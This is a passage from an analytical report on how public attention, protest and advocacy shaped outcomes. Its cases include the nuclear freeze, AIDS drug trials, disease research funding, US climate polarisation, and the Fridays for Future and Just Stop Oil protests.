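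*Unfinished Business* is still good evidence that money follows public attention, though it does not prove that attention was the cause, since the same disasters may have led to both. It also suggests that a lack of public attention is not enough to make the government follow the experts. The government had not followed them on global warming, which was one of the largest risks on their list and drew the least public concern. Allen expected people to rank global warming higher once they knew more about it.

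### Nuclear war

The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the proposal in 1980 and kept it simple enough for a ballot paper. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, marched in New York in June 1982. That November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the idea. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze throughout and won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who supported it.

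On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Social scientists knew the date in advance, so they could question people before and after. Adams and colleagues, in *Before and After The Day After* (1986), found hardly any change in opinions about defence or arms control. Feldman and Sigelman, in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), found that the film did more to make people think about nuclear war than to change which policies they preferred.

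These results are weaker evidence against publicity than they appear, because around 70% of Americans already supported a freeze in most polls, which left few people to convert. Newspapers had also discussed the film for weeks, so part of its effect may have come before the "before" interviews. Still, if a film with such a large audience changed opinion so little, a campaigner can't assume that a frightening film will produce demands for a particular policy.

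The film did affect Reagan, who saw it that October and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about why. Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the protesters in America and Europe, while others emphasise the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or Reagan's long-held dislike of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, when the American campaign was already fading, so the campaign alone does not easily explain the timing.

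The effect on research was mixed. Large foundations such as Carnegie and MacArthur put new money into research on avoiding nuclear war. But in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences. Frances FitzGerald argues in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) that he did so partly to answer the freeze campaign. If she is right, public fear of nuclear weapons helped bring about a huge military research programme that most freeze campaigners opposed.

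### AIDS

In the 1980s, AIDS usually killed people within a few years, and testing a new drug could take longer than that. Researchers typically gave some patients a new drug and others a placebo, excluded anyone taking other medicines, and counted deaths. Activists in ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, objected that this was cruel and bad science. Desperate patients shared their pills or secretly took other drugs, which spoiled the comparison. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how some activists taught themselves immunology and statistics until researchers took their advice and gave them seats on the committees that designed trials.

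In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may be sold. Over the next four years the government made two important changes. A "parallel track" let some patients who could not join a trial take the experimental drug. "Accelerated approval" let a company sell a drug on evidence that it improved a laboratory measure, such as the number of immune cells in the blood, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer.

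The second change carried a risk that became clear in 1993, when the Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France found that starting the drug AZT early raised patients' immune cell counts but didn't make them live longer. The movement had demanded faster approval, but some activists now asked the government to require larger trials before approving new drugs, and others accused them of delaying treatment. This partly answers Leicht's worry that a popular movement gets stuck on outdated demands, though these activists were unusual in having both technical knowledge and a personal reason to get the answer right.

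In 1995 and 1996 the government used accelerated approval for a new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, and deaths fell sharply once doctors combined them with older drugs. Activism probably brought the protease inhibitors to patients sooner, though activists did not discover them, and drug companies and conservatives who disliked regulation also wanted faster approval. The activists' opponents were officials and researchers who could be persuaded, and a Republican administration was sympathetic to part of the activists' request.

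### Who pays when one disease gets more?

AIDS activists also sought money, and campaigners for other diseases copied them. The number of large disease charities in the United States grew from 400 to more than 1,000 by 2003, according to Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012). When campaigners win money for one disease, that case alone cannot show whether total research funding grew or other research lost money.

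In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best examined federal research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 and found that diseases with strong advocacy organisations received more money. Because she followed the same diseases over time, she could take account of lasting differences between them, such as how deadly they are. But in some cases advocacy may not have caused the extra funding, since a promising discovery can attract both research money and hopeful patients who set up an organisation.

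Comparing diseases also cannot show whether advocacy enlarges the total budget. Suppose two diseases each receive $100 million, and after a campaign for the first, it receives $20 million more than the second. Congress could have produced that gap by adding $20 million for the first disease, or by moving $10 million to it from the second and leaving the total at $200 million. The NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003. Disease charities lobbied for the increase, but so did universities and drug companies, and government revenues were unusually large in those years. Best's evidence is therefore much stronger on which diseases received the money than on how much there was in total.

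Her most interesting finding is that Congress came to divide the money more closely according to mortality over the period. Advocates for other diseases argued that AIDS received too much for the number of people it affected. By one comparison from 1984, repeated in the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012), the government spent $11,000 on research for every AIDS patient and $400 for every breast cancer patient. "Dollars per death" became a common way to compare diseases. Politicians also began to regard patients, instead of scientists, as the people who benefited from research.

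Campaigners who only wanted more for their own disease helped to create a rule that applied to everyone, and in one respect the rule was fairer than what came before. But with the new focus on patients, it also mattered whether the public thought they deserved help. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* describes how Best used lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, to show that stigmatised diseases lost out. A count of deaths also neglects diseases that disable people without killing them, and it would give nothing to a danger that has not killed anyone yet.

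Advocacy clearly redistributed research money and changed the argument about who should get it, but there is no proof that it increased the total. Whether the total grew matters less for a new field with almost no funding, where a small transfer from a large budget could make a big difference, than for the patients whose research loses that money.

### What separated success from failure

Four factors help explain why some of these demands succeeded: what the remedy cost, who opposed it, whether people could see a victim, and whether anyone had the power to grant the demand.

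| Demand | Cost of the remedy | Main opponents | Visible victims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop riskier gene splicing in Cambridge | Delay for a few laboratories | University scientists | None | A six-month pause, then rules |
| Take CFCs out of spray cans | Low | Aerosol and chemical companies | None yet | US ban within four years |
| Clean up toxic dumps | High | Oil and chemical companies | Families at Love Canal | Federal fund within about two years |
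| Freeze nuclear arsenals | High, in the government's view | The president | None | No freeze |
| Open up AIDS drug trials | Moderate | Some officials and researchers | Patients | New rules within about five years |

Five cases cannot show how much each feature contributed, especially because the features tend to occur together. For instance, opponents have less reason to fight a cheap remedy. Comparisons within a case are more convincing. In 1978, the science, companies and voters were much the same for spray cans and refrigerators, but only spray cans had cheap alternatives to CFCs, and CFCs were removed only from spray cans. This is strong evidence that cost mattered. Ozone may therefore be a poor guide to climate change, where the remedy is much harder to supply.

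Superfund shows that a costly law can pass if the people paying for it are unpopular. Oil and chemical companies were a concentrated and wealthy opponent, the kind Culpepper expected to win in private, but Love Canal made it hard for them to keep the matter private. They still influenced the result, since Congress removed a plan to compensate people injured by toxic waste before passing the law. The nuclear freeze campaign faced a different kind of opponent in Reagan. Voters already knew about the freeze and mostly liked it, so campaigners had little left to gain by involving more people, and Reagan could offer the same voters his own answer to their fear.

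Visible victims seem to help more with raising money than with passing laws. Governments restricted CFCs before anyone could identify a person harmed by ozone loss, and Cambridge regulated gene splicing without any victims. Love Canal and AIDS had identifiable victims, and both brought in large sums. The drawback is that money goes to the victims people notice and sympathise with. Indoor air pollution also harmed people, but one at a time, in their own homes, with nobody obvious to blame.

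Campaigners may have the most control over what they ask for. Cambridge's council could pause experiments within the city, and the drug regulator could change its rules on who received an experimental medicine. Nobody in Washington could grant a nuclear freeze alone, because it depended on Moscow and on inspections that the two governments had never agreed on. The proposal's simplicity won votes, but it also let politicians support it without giving much up. Three weeks after the House passed the freeze resolution, it voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, with the help of some members who had voted for the freeze.

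## How climate change became a party issue, 1988 to 2010

In his 1987 article on the EPA's rankings, Allen expected people to rank global warming higher once they knew more about it. Over the next two decades almost every American heard about it, but global warming still came last when Gallup asked about eight environmental problems in March 2010. By then supporters of the two parties also disagreed about whether it was happening. People who warn that publicity polarises usually have this case in mind.

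### From Hansen's testimony to the failed bill

In June 1988, during a hot and dry summer, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the planet's warming was not a natural fluctuation. Few Americans had heard of global warming before that summer, according to the political scientist Deborah Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). By 2006, 91% said they had. The share who told Gallup they did not understand it at all fell from 22% in 1992 to 3% in 2010.

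In 1990 Republicans and Democrats worried about global warming almost equally. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. But that December, after Vice President Al Gore flew to Japan to help the talks along, governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions only for rich countries. President Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the public debate of autumn 1997 and found that opinion had hardly changed overall, but that supporters of the two parties had begun to diverge.

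Gore's documentary about climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, opened across the country on 2 June 2006. It won an Academy Award the next year, and Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. News coverage peaked in 2007, rose again around the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 and then fell sharply.

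In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The bill would have set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. In July 2010 Senate Democratic leaders dropped it without holding a vote.

*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) compiles Gallup's results by party. The table gives the percentage who said the effects of global warming had already begun, and the percentage who said human activity was the main cause of rising temperatures.

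| Year | Already begun: Republicans | Already begun: Democrats | Gap | Human cause: Republicans | Human cause: Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 | 52 | 4 | not asked | not asked | |
| 2001 | 49 | 61 | 12 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| 2006 | 45 | 70 | 25 | 44 | 69 | 25 |
| 2008 | 42 | 76 | 34 | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| 2010 | 29 | 70 | 41 | 31 | 68 | 37 |

Gallup interviewed about a thousand adults each time, so each party's figure comes from a few hundred people. A change of three or four points may be chance, but the larger changes are clear. Up to 2008, the gap between the parties on whether warming had begun grew mainly because the share of Democrats who believed it had begun rose by 24 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 6. After 2008, the share fell in both parties, by 13 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats.

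The film may have widened the split between the parties, but the split already existed. Gallup has run this poll every March since 2001, so the 2006 figures come from before the film, and the parties were already 25 points apart on both questions. Their gap on whether the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming had grown from 10 points in 1997 to 38 in 2004.

A party's average opinion can also change because people join or leave the party. Suppose 42 of 100 Republicans think warming has begun, and 15 of those 42 stop calling themselves Republicans. The share of Republicans who think so falls from 42% to 32% (27 of 85), although nobody has changed their opinion about the climate. Some of this probably happened, but it can't fully explain the change among Republicans, because the share of all Americans who thought warming had begun also fell, from 61% in 2008 to 50% in 2010.

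### Following one side and recoiling from the other

Most people cannot check climate science themselves, so party cues are an obvious possible explanation for why they divided. If cues divided them, the people who follow politics should be the most divided, because they know where their side stands.

Guber tested this with Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. She scored each person's total worry about six environmental problems from 0 to 18, then estimated how well party and ideology predicted the score, holding age, education, income, race and gender constant. A liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. The 2010 figure combines two three-point scales, one for party and one for ideology. Each step towards the Democrats added 0.96 points and each step towards liberalism added 1.27, so two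 steps on both scales added 4.46. Even in 2010, all these traits together explained only 16% of the variation in worry between people, up from 2% in 1990.

Guber then divided people by how well they said they understood global warming. Democrats who said they understood it well worried more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. She concluded that people sort themselves by party as they pick up information, because the information comes with party cues. If she is right, a campaign that only spreads awareness will widen the gap between the parties.

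People rated their own understanding, however, and someone who has firmly rejected the science may say that he understands it very well. The pattern was similar when people were divided by education, which does not depend on self-assessment. In graphs by the political scientist Michael Tesler, published in The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), better-educated liberals and conservatives were further apart on global warming than less-educated ones. Krosnick's group, by contrast, had found in 1997 that the people who knew least were the most likely to follow their party. That may have been true only while the party positions were new, but Guber's three polls are not enough to determine whether it was.

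Voters can follow cues from their own party, but they can also move away from a position because a politician they dislike has taken it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argued that this reaction explains much of the growth in Republican scepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014, and a rougher annual measure from 1986. They used software to measure how often politicians from each party appeared in climate news and to identify the positions they took.

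Merkley and Stecula reported in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* that Democrats at times featured in more than half of all climate stories, and that at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans became rarer in the coverage after 2001 and eventually appeared in less than 10% of it. Their messages were mixed, and fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency. Republican voters who followed the news therefore heard about the climate mostly from Democrats, especially Al Gore. In 2007 he appeared in nearly a quarter of the television networks' climate broadcasts and in more than half of Fox News's climate stories. About 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him when his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out.

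Merkley and Stecula compared the timing of Democratic cues in climate news with that of Republican scepticism. If scepticism usually rises after the cues increase and rarely before, it is unlikely to have brought the Democrats into the news. They found that the cues did tend to come first, but this doesn't show that they caused the scepticism. A climate bill puts its Democratic sponsors on television at once, and it also prompts the companies it threatens to start a campaign, which may take a few months to reach voters. That campaign could produce the same pattern even if the cues had no effect on Republicans.

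An experiment can rule out this kind of coincidence. Merkley and Stecula surveyed 3,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and varied the party cues they saw. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers. So the recoil does happen, at least for a few minutes among people who take paid online surveys. An experiment with a single message cannot show how much of the national change over ten years the recoil caused.

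Any one message may have only a small effect. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested cues as they appear in ordinary news reports and found that most people barely changed their views on policy. Small effects might still build up over years of coverage, or people might stop reacting once they have made up their minds.

The Gallup figures don't fit the recoil theory perfectly either. Between 2006 and 2008, when Gore was most prominent, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun went from 45% to 42%, a change within the margin of error. It fell steeply afterwards, when Barack Obama was president and a climate bill was before Congress. A defender of the theory could reply that Obama was a more powerful Democratic messenger than Gore.

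### The organised opposition

Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, sociologists who have followed the subject since the 1990s, put more weight on what they call the denial countermovement. A countermovement is organised opposition to a campaign, often funded by the interests the campaign threatens. Dunlap and colleagues describe this one as including fossil fuel companies and business associations, conservative think tanks and their donors, sympathetic media, bloggers and a small number of scientists who disputed the mainstream view. It mainly spread doubt about climate science. As long as voters believed that scientists were still arguing, they had no reason to accept the cost of cutting emissions.

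On this account, the countermovement became much stronger in 2009 because Obama's election and the Democratic majorities in Congress made a climate law likely for the first time. Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against Obama. It and similar groups directed some of the protesters' anger at the climate bill. Rejecting climate science then became normal among Republican politicians and activists.

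The timing fits the steep fall in Republican belief after 2008. It also fits the fall in the share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed warming was occurring, from 65% in 2008 to 52% in 2010, although the scientific evidence had not weakened. In late 2009, leaked emails from the University of East Anglia in Britain also embarrassed climate scientists, and opponents claimed the emails showed researchers manipulating data.

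Merkley and Stecula doubt that the countermovement had much direct influence on the public. In the coverage they studied, from 1984 to 2014, people or groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of the articles. Industry groups appeared more often but expressed denial only 16% of the time, mostly around the Kyoto talks. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. If doubt in the news had driven the party gap, the gap should have been widest in the late 1990s and then narrowed.

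George Marshall, who founded Climate Outreach, answered them in an exchange that the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* summarised. He granted that oil companies and think tanks may not have created denial by themselves, but argued that they had supplied the stories people used to fill a gap in their understanding. He also objected to counting all messages equally. A scientist speaks with caveats, while a practised performer with a good story can speak with complete certainty, so one appearance by the performer may outweigh several by scientists.

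A further weakness in the reply to Dunlap and McCright is that the countermovement could influence voters without appearing in the news. Merkley and Stecula accept that organised denial may have influenced Republican politicians, and they also argue that voters take their opinions from politicians. If so, a lobby could change the opinions of millions of voters by persuading only a few hundred politicians. A count of news stories would show the resulting party cue but not the money behind it. Republican messages did change as this would predict, and during Obama's second term more than 40% of them opposed climate science or climate action.

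The two explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because the party cue explanation describes how opinions spread among voters and the countermovement explanation describes why Republican leaders took their position. They conflict seriously only over the years before 2009, when the gap grew from 4 points to 34 while most Republican politicians were vague or silent. Merkley and Stecula have the better case for those years, because the growth came mostly from Democrats, who were hearing a clear message from their own side.

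### The recession and the weakness of science lessons

Americans lost jobs and homes in 2008 and 2009, and people with urgent worries may have paid less attention to distant ones. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to separate the economy's effect from other influences. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010 and compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, cues from politicians, and campaigning by both sides.

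Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects on concern about climate change. Scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had no detectable effect. Media coverage mattered, but it largely depended on what politicians were doing and on the economy. When two of the researchers extended the series to the end of 2013, scientific information had no effect on concern, but weather did.

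That reversal is one reason for caution. Another is that the nine years of data contain only 36 quarters, which is few for comparing five influences that often changed together. Brulle and his colleagues also reported in a footnote that when they added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, none of the other influences was statistically significant. They gave technical reasons for leaving it out, and statisticians disagree about whether to include it, but a result that depends on this choice is not secure. The weak effect of science information is easier to believe than the exact ranking of the other influences, because it agrees with Guber's finding that knowledge pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, and those movements cancel out in a national average.

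The index also measures total concern, not the gap between the parties. A recession that makes everyone worry equally less about the climate lowers the total without changing the gap. Guber found that worry about air and water pollution fell at roughly the same time, so something broader than climate politics contributed to the decline. A crude estimate can assume that the recession explains all of the 6-point fall among Democrats between 2008 and 2010, and that it affected Republicans equally. That leaves 7 points of the Republicans' 13-point fall, or fewer if the recession affected them more, to be explained by the countermovement, the bill and the new president.

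### What the film got people to do

In *The Al Gore Effect*, the economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) examined whether Gore's film led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects such as wind farms or tree planting that aim to cancel out the buyer's own emissions. He used records of 12,902 purchases made between March 2006 and March 2008 from Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sells offsets, and a list from the film's distributor of the 1,389 zip codes (American postal districts) where the film had played.

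Even before the film opened, people living near cinemas that would show it bought more offsets than people elsewhere, so Jacobsen compared changes in purchases instead of levels. He measured how much more purchases rose in June and July 2006 in zip codes within ten miles of a showing than in those further away. The extra rise was due to the film if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends were similar before the film arrived and after it left cinemas, which supports that assumption.

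Purchases near showings of the film rose by about 50% more than elsewhere, with estimates ranging from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical method. The effect appeared to be larger within five miles of a showing than between five and ten. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any polls taken before and after the film.

The effect was tiny in absolute numbers. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets in those areas over the two months, of which Jacobsen attributed 182 to the film, worth about $16,000. Even if every company that sold offsets had had the same increase, the total would have equalled one year's emissions from 5,500 households, in a country with over 100 million. The effect was close to zero by October. When the annual offsets ran out a year later, he found no sign that people who had bought them because of the film renewed them. Carbonfund did not send a specific reminder,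 so some of them may have forgotten.

The film's estimated effect on offset purchases was slightly larger in conservative areas, though the difference could easily be chance. There may still have been a backlash, because Republicans annoyed by Gore's publicity had probably never planned to buy offsets, so their annoyance would not appear in the sales figures. Opinion polls are no clearer. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% during the two months when most people saw the film in cinemas. But between its release and 2010, the share who saw "solid evidence" of any warming fell from 77% to 59%. Neither change has a comparison group, though the rise and fall resemble Downs's cycle.

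### Did cap-and-trade fail because its backers worked inside?

The backers of cap-and-trade failed to get a law through Congress before the slump. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) tried to explain why. The main group behind the bill was the United States Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of environmental organisations and large companies. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), the partnership focused on making deals in Congress instead of organising supporters. Democrats from states that produce coal, oil and gas reliably opposed limits on carbon, so the partnership needed Republican votes, which it expected its business members to win.

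The plan had seemed reasonable. According to Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, had his own cap-and-trade plan, as did the leading Democrats. But the Republican Party was changing while the coalition bargained. A company could offer a Republican senator a favourable clause in the bill but could not protect him from the conservative activists who would vote in his next primary. In Skocpol's view, only the opponents had an organised public behind them. Insiders had written the bill, and pollsters and advertising writers had to sell it to everyone else.

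Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for Obama's health care law, which Congress passed in March 2010. Both campaigns faced the same president, Congress and recession, so none of these alone can explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The health campaign included Health Care for America Now, a coalition that organised supporters around the country and pressed politicians from the left. For climate policy, she recommended "cap and dividend", which would sell permits to polluters and return much of the money to ordinary citizens. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy* (2013) pointed out that people would then get something immediately instead of a promise of less damage in the future.

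The two campaigns she compares differed in more than their organising. Obama gave health care priority. The reformers also made inside deals with drug companies and other industries, so the outside strategy was not solely responsible for the health law. The law offered insurance to people who lacked it, while the climate bill would have raised energy prices for a benefit that nobody could see. No Republican in either chamber voted for the final health law, so if popular organising helped, it did so by holding Democrats together. That would have been harder on climate because several Democratic senators represented coal or oil states.

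A reply in Grist's *Beyond baby steps analyzing the cap and trade flop* found the whole debate too narrow because getting a bill through Congress was at best half of the task. It argued that a partial health reform still helps some patients, but warming has a physical deadline, so a small carbon price would achieve less than it would have a decade or two earlier. This is a fair point about the bill's value, but it makes Skocpol's problem harder, because a stronger bill would have met stronger opposition. Weaver, in *Controversial Study Probes Reasons for Climate Bill Failure*, reported that Skocpol blamed environmental groups for failing to understand their opponents. Dunlap and colleagues listed the reliance on corporate partners as one of several causes of the bill's failure, along with the recession, Obama's priorities, organised denial and general hostility between the parties.

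Cap-and-trade also cannot be treated as a test of quiet policy-making, because by 2009 climate change had already been the subject of an Oscar-winning film, a Nobel Peace Prize and debate in a presidential campaign. The bill's backers used an inside strategy on an issue the public was already watching, so they lacked both obscurity and organised public support. Bazelon and Yglesias's advice to avoid publicity would have come too late to help them. Many climate campaigners later turned to mass protest.

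### Attention with and without party leaders

Most Americans first learned about global warming in 1988, yet in 1997 the parties were only 4 points apart on whether it had begun, which suggests that attention alone was not enough to polarise people. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that in the 1990s, before the media presented the subject as a party dispute, conservatives who paid close attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Later, how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their scepticism.

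Many American conservatives also reject the scientific consensus on evolution, but Tesler found that following the news made no difference to their views on it. Political news therefore does not make conservatives distrust science in general, and its effect on climate opinion presumably came from what politicians and commentators said about the climate. Among the countries Tesler compared, the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both more scepticism about climate change among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. People elsewhere heard about climate change too, so the American pattern must have had causes beyond publicity.

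This evidence suggests that the messengers and the opposition directly caused the split. Attention still played a part, since voters cannot follow a politician's cue, or react against it, until they hear it. Ten years of hostility between senators would have done little to public opinion if nobody had reported it. Attention probably also drew in some of the opposition. Fossil fuel companies would have noticed a climate bill in any case, but the Tea Party groups needed an issue their supporters had heard of, and a famous Democrat had spent three years publicizing climate change.

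For a campaigner, then, the choice of spokesman matters as much as the size of the audience. A national survey experiment by Tesler suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. Merkley and Stecula likewise recommend conservative messengers. But Republicans willing to speak were harder to find in 2010 than in 2006. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who accepted climate science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary by a huge margin in June 2010. He had also voted for the unpopular bank bailout, so his views on climate may not have decided the result, but other Republicans could still have taken his defeat as a warning.

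## Climate movements, laws and research, 2010 to 2026

Once global warming was well known and partisan, more attention could introduce few new people to it, but might still win votes, laws or research money. After the cap-and-trade bill failed, many campaigners focused on mass protest. The best evidence of what protest achieved comes from Germany and Britain, where climate change divided voters less than in the United States.

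### School strikes and Green votes

In 2018 the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began skipping school to protest outside parliament. Fridays for Future, the movement that followed, brought out up to 1.4 million people in Germany at its peak in 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy*. Germany's Green Party gained votes at about the same time. But places that already leaned Green probably had more protests, so simply comparing votes in places with more and fewer protests cannot establish whether the protests won votes.

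Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, tried to get around this. They listed 3,906 protests and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people travelled to them from each German county, counting only travel above the usual level. They then measured the change in each county's Green vote since the previous election, which removes any lasting difference between counties. Where participation was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an active county and an average one), the Green share rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points. The Greens had averaged 15.4%, so this was about 5% more votes.

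Some counties may have been turning Green in 2019 for other reasons, which could have produced both the protests and the votes. To check this, Fabel and colleagues used rainfall on 15 March 2019, the first global strike day, when bad weather kept some people at home regardless of their politics. If counties that were unusually wet that day later gave the Greens less support, the protests probably mattered. They estimated a gain of 0.43 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.85. A more standard version of the calculation gave a much larger estimate, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. The rainfall results are therefore stronger evidence that protest helped the Greens than of how much it helped.

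In a working paper, the political scientist António Valentim compared the change in the Green vote in places that had protests with the change in places that had none. He also found that protests raised the Green vote, and that repeated protests raised it further. A summary from LSE (2025) put the gain at 2 to 2.5 points in the municipalities concerned. This doesn't contradict the smaller figure, which comes from comparing more participation with less.

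Turnout hardly changed, so the extra Green votes came from people who had supported other parties. In a survey of more than 76,000 Germans, people living with children under 18 were more likely to say they would switch to the Greens when they lived in a county that had seen more protest, but there was no such pattern among people without children at home. This suggests that teenagers persuaded their parents, which would be hard for most other movements to copy. Local newspapers also printed more about climate change where protests were larger.

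These effects explain only a small part of the Greens' success. The German economic research institute ifo (2022) used an earlier version of the phone study to attribute about 7% of the party's gain, 0.45 of 6.3 points, to the protests. That figure may be too low, because comparisons between counties miss anything that reached the whole country at once, such as Thunberg's appearances on television. During 2019 the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the country's most pressing issues rose from about 10% to almost 60%, and comparing counties cannot show how much of that rise the movement caused.

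Some policy followed. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government's climate plans were inadequate, and the government adopted stricter targets. The Greens joined the national government that December. But Green European Journal's *What happened to Germany’s climate movement* judged that the "Green Wave" did not produce rapid or bold policy. In 2023 a law to replace oil and gas boilers set off a bitter public dispute, and in the 2025 election the Greens' share fell to 11.6%, from almost 15% in 2021. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* reported that 2,000 to 3,000 people joined the climate strike in Berlin before that election, compared with about 20,000 before the previous one. Participation fell but the stricter targets remained, which fits the pattern Downs described.

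Protest may also have influenced companies directly. Santi and Torsin (2026), in *Climate strikes and corporate emissions*, found that American companies with headquarters within 5 km of a September 2019 climate strike later cut emissions from their own operations by about 12% relative to other companies. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the result more believable. But the strikes took place mostly in cities, where companies may have faced other pressure from investors, staff or local government after 2019. The total reduction was about 5.3 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly a thousandth of annual US emissions.

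### Blocked roads and the radical flank effect

Some activists concluded that peaceful marches were too easy to ignore. Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, blocked roads, interrupted sporting events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Last Generation used similar tactics in Germany.

The radical flank effect occurs when a cause's most extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate groups. Radicals might make the moderates look reasonable, or they might damage the whole movement's reputation, which Leicht fears will happen in AI safety.

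Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about a group that used either peaceful or extreme tactics, and then all read the same description of a second, peaceful group. In the climate experiment, support for the second group averaged 73.2 on a 100-point scale among those who had read about extreme tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful ones. The other experiment, on animal rights, also varied the first group's demands. An extreme demand, to end all human use of animals, did little to change support for the second group, so the tactics seem to have produced the effect.

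In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design may favour a positive result. People who read about two groups within a few minutes are likely to compare them, whereas someone who sees a roadblock on the news in May and gets a leaflet from a moderate charity in July may remember only that they dislike climate activists.

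*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, a 2024 journal article by Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, offers a better test because it studied a real blockade. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries over it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov interview the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased.

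The whole country saw the news, so there was no unexposed group to compare with, and the annual United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. The figures also suggest that something besides the blockade raised support for Friends of the Earth. Between the interviews, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If the blockade worked only by making people more aware of Just Stop Oil, it would account for about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in support, or roughly a third.

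Social Change Lab replied that if general climate news had caused the link, people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policy. They had not, and if anything their support had fallen slightly. This is a reasonable defence of the radical flank effect, but it counts against Just Stop Oil, because the awareness that helped a moderate charity did not increase support for the policies both organisations wanted. There were also weak signs that people who disliked climate groups moved further against climate policy while sympathisers moved towards it.

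Later studies have not settled the matter:

| Study | What it examined | Effect on moderate groups | Effect on policy or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Experiment with 8,001 people in France | No gain | Support for climate policy fell, more so after more extreme tactics |
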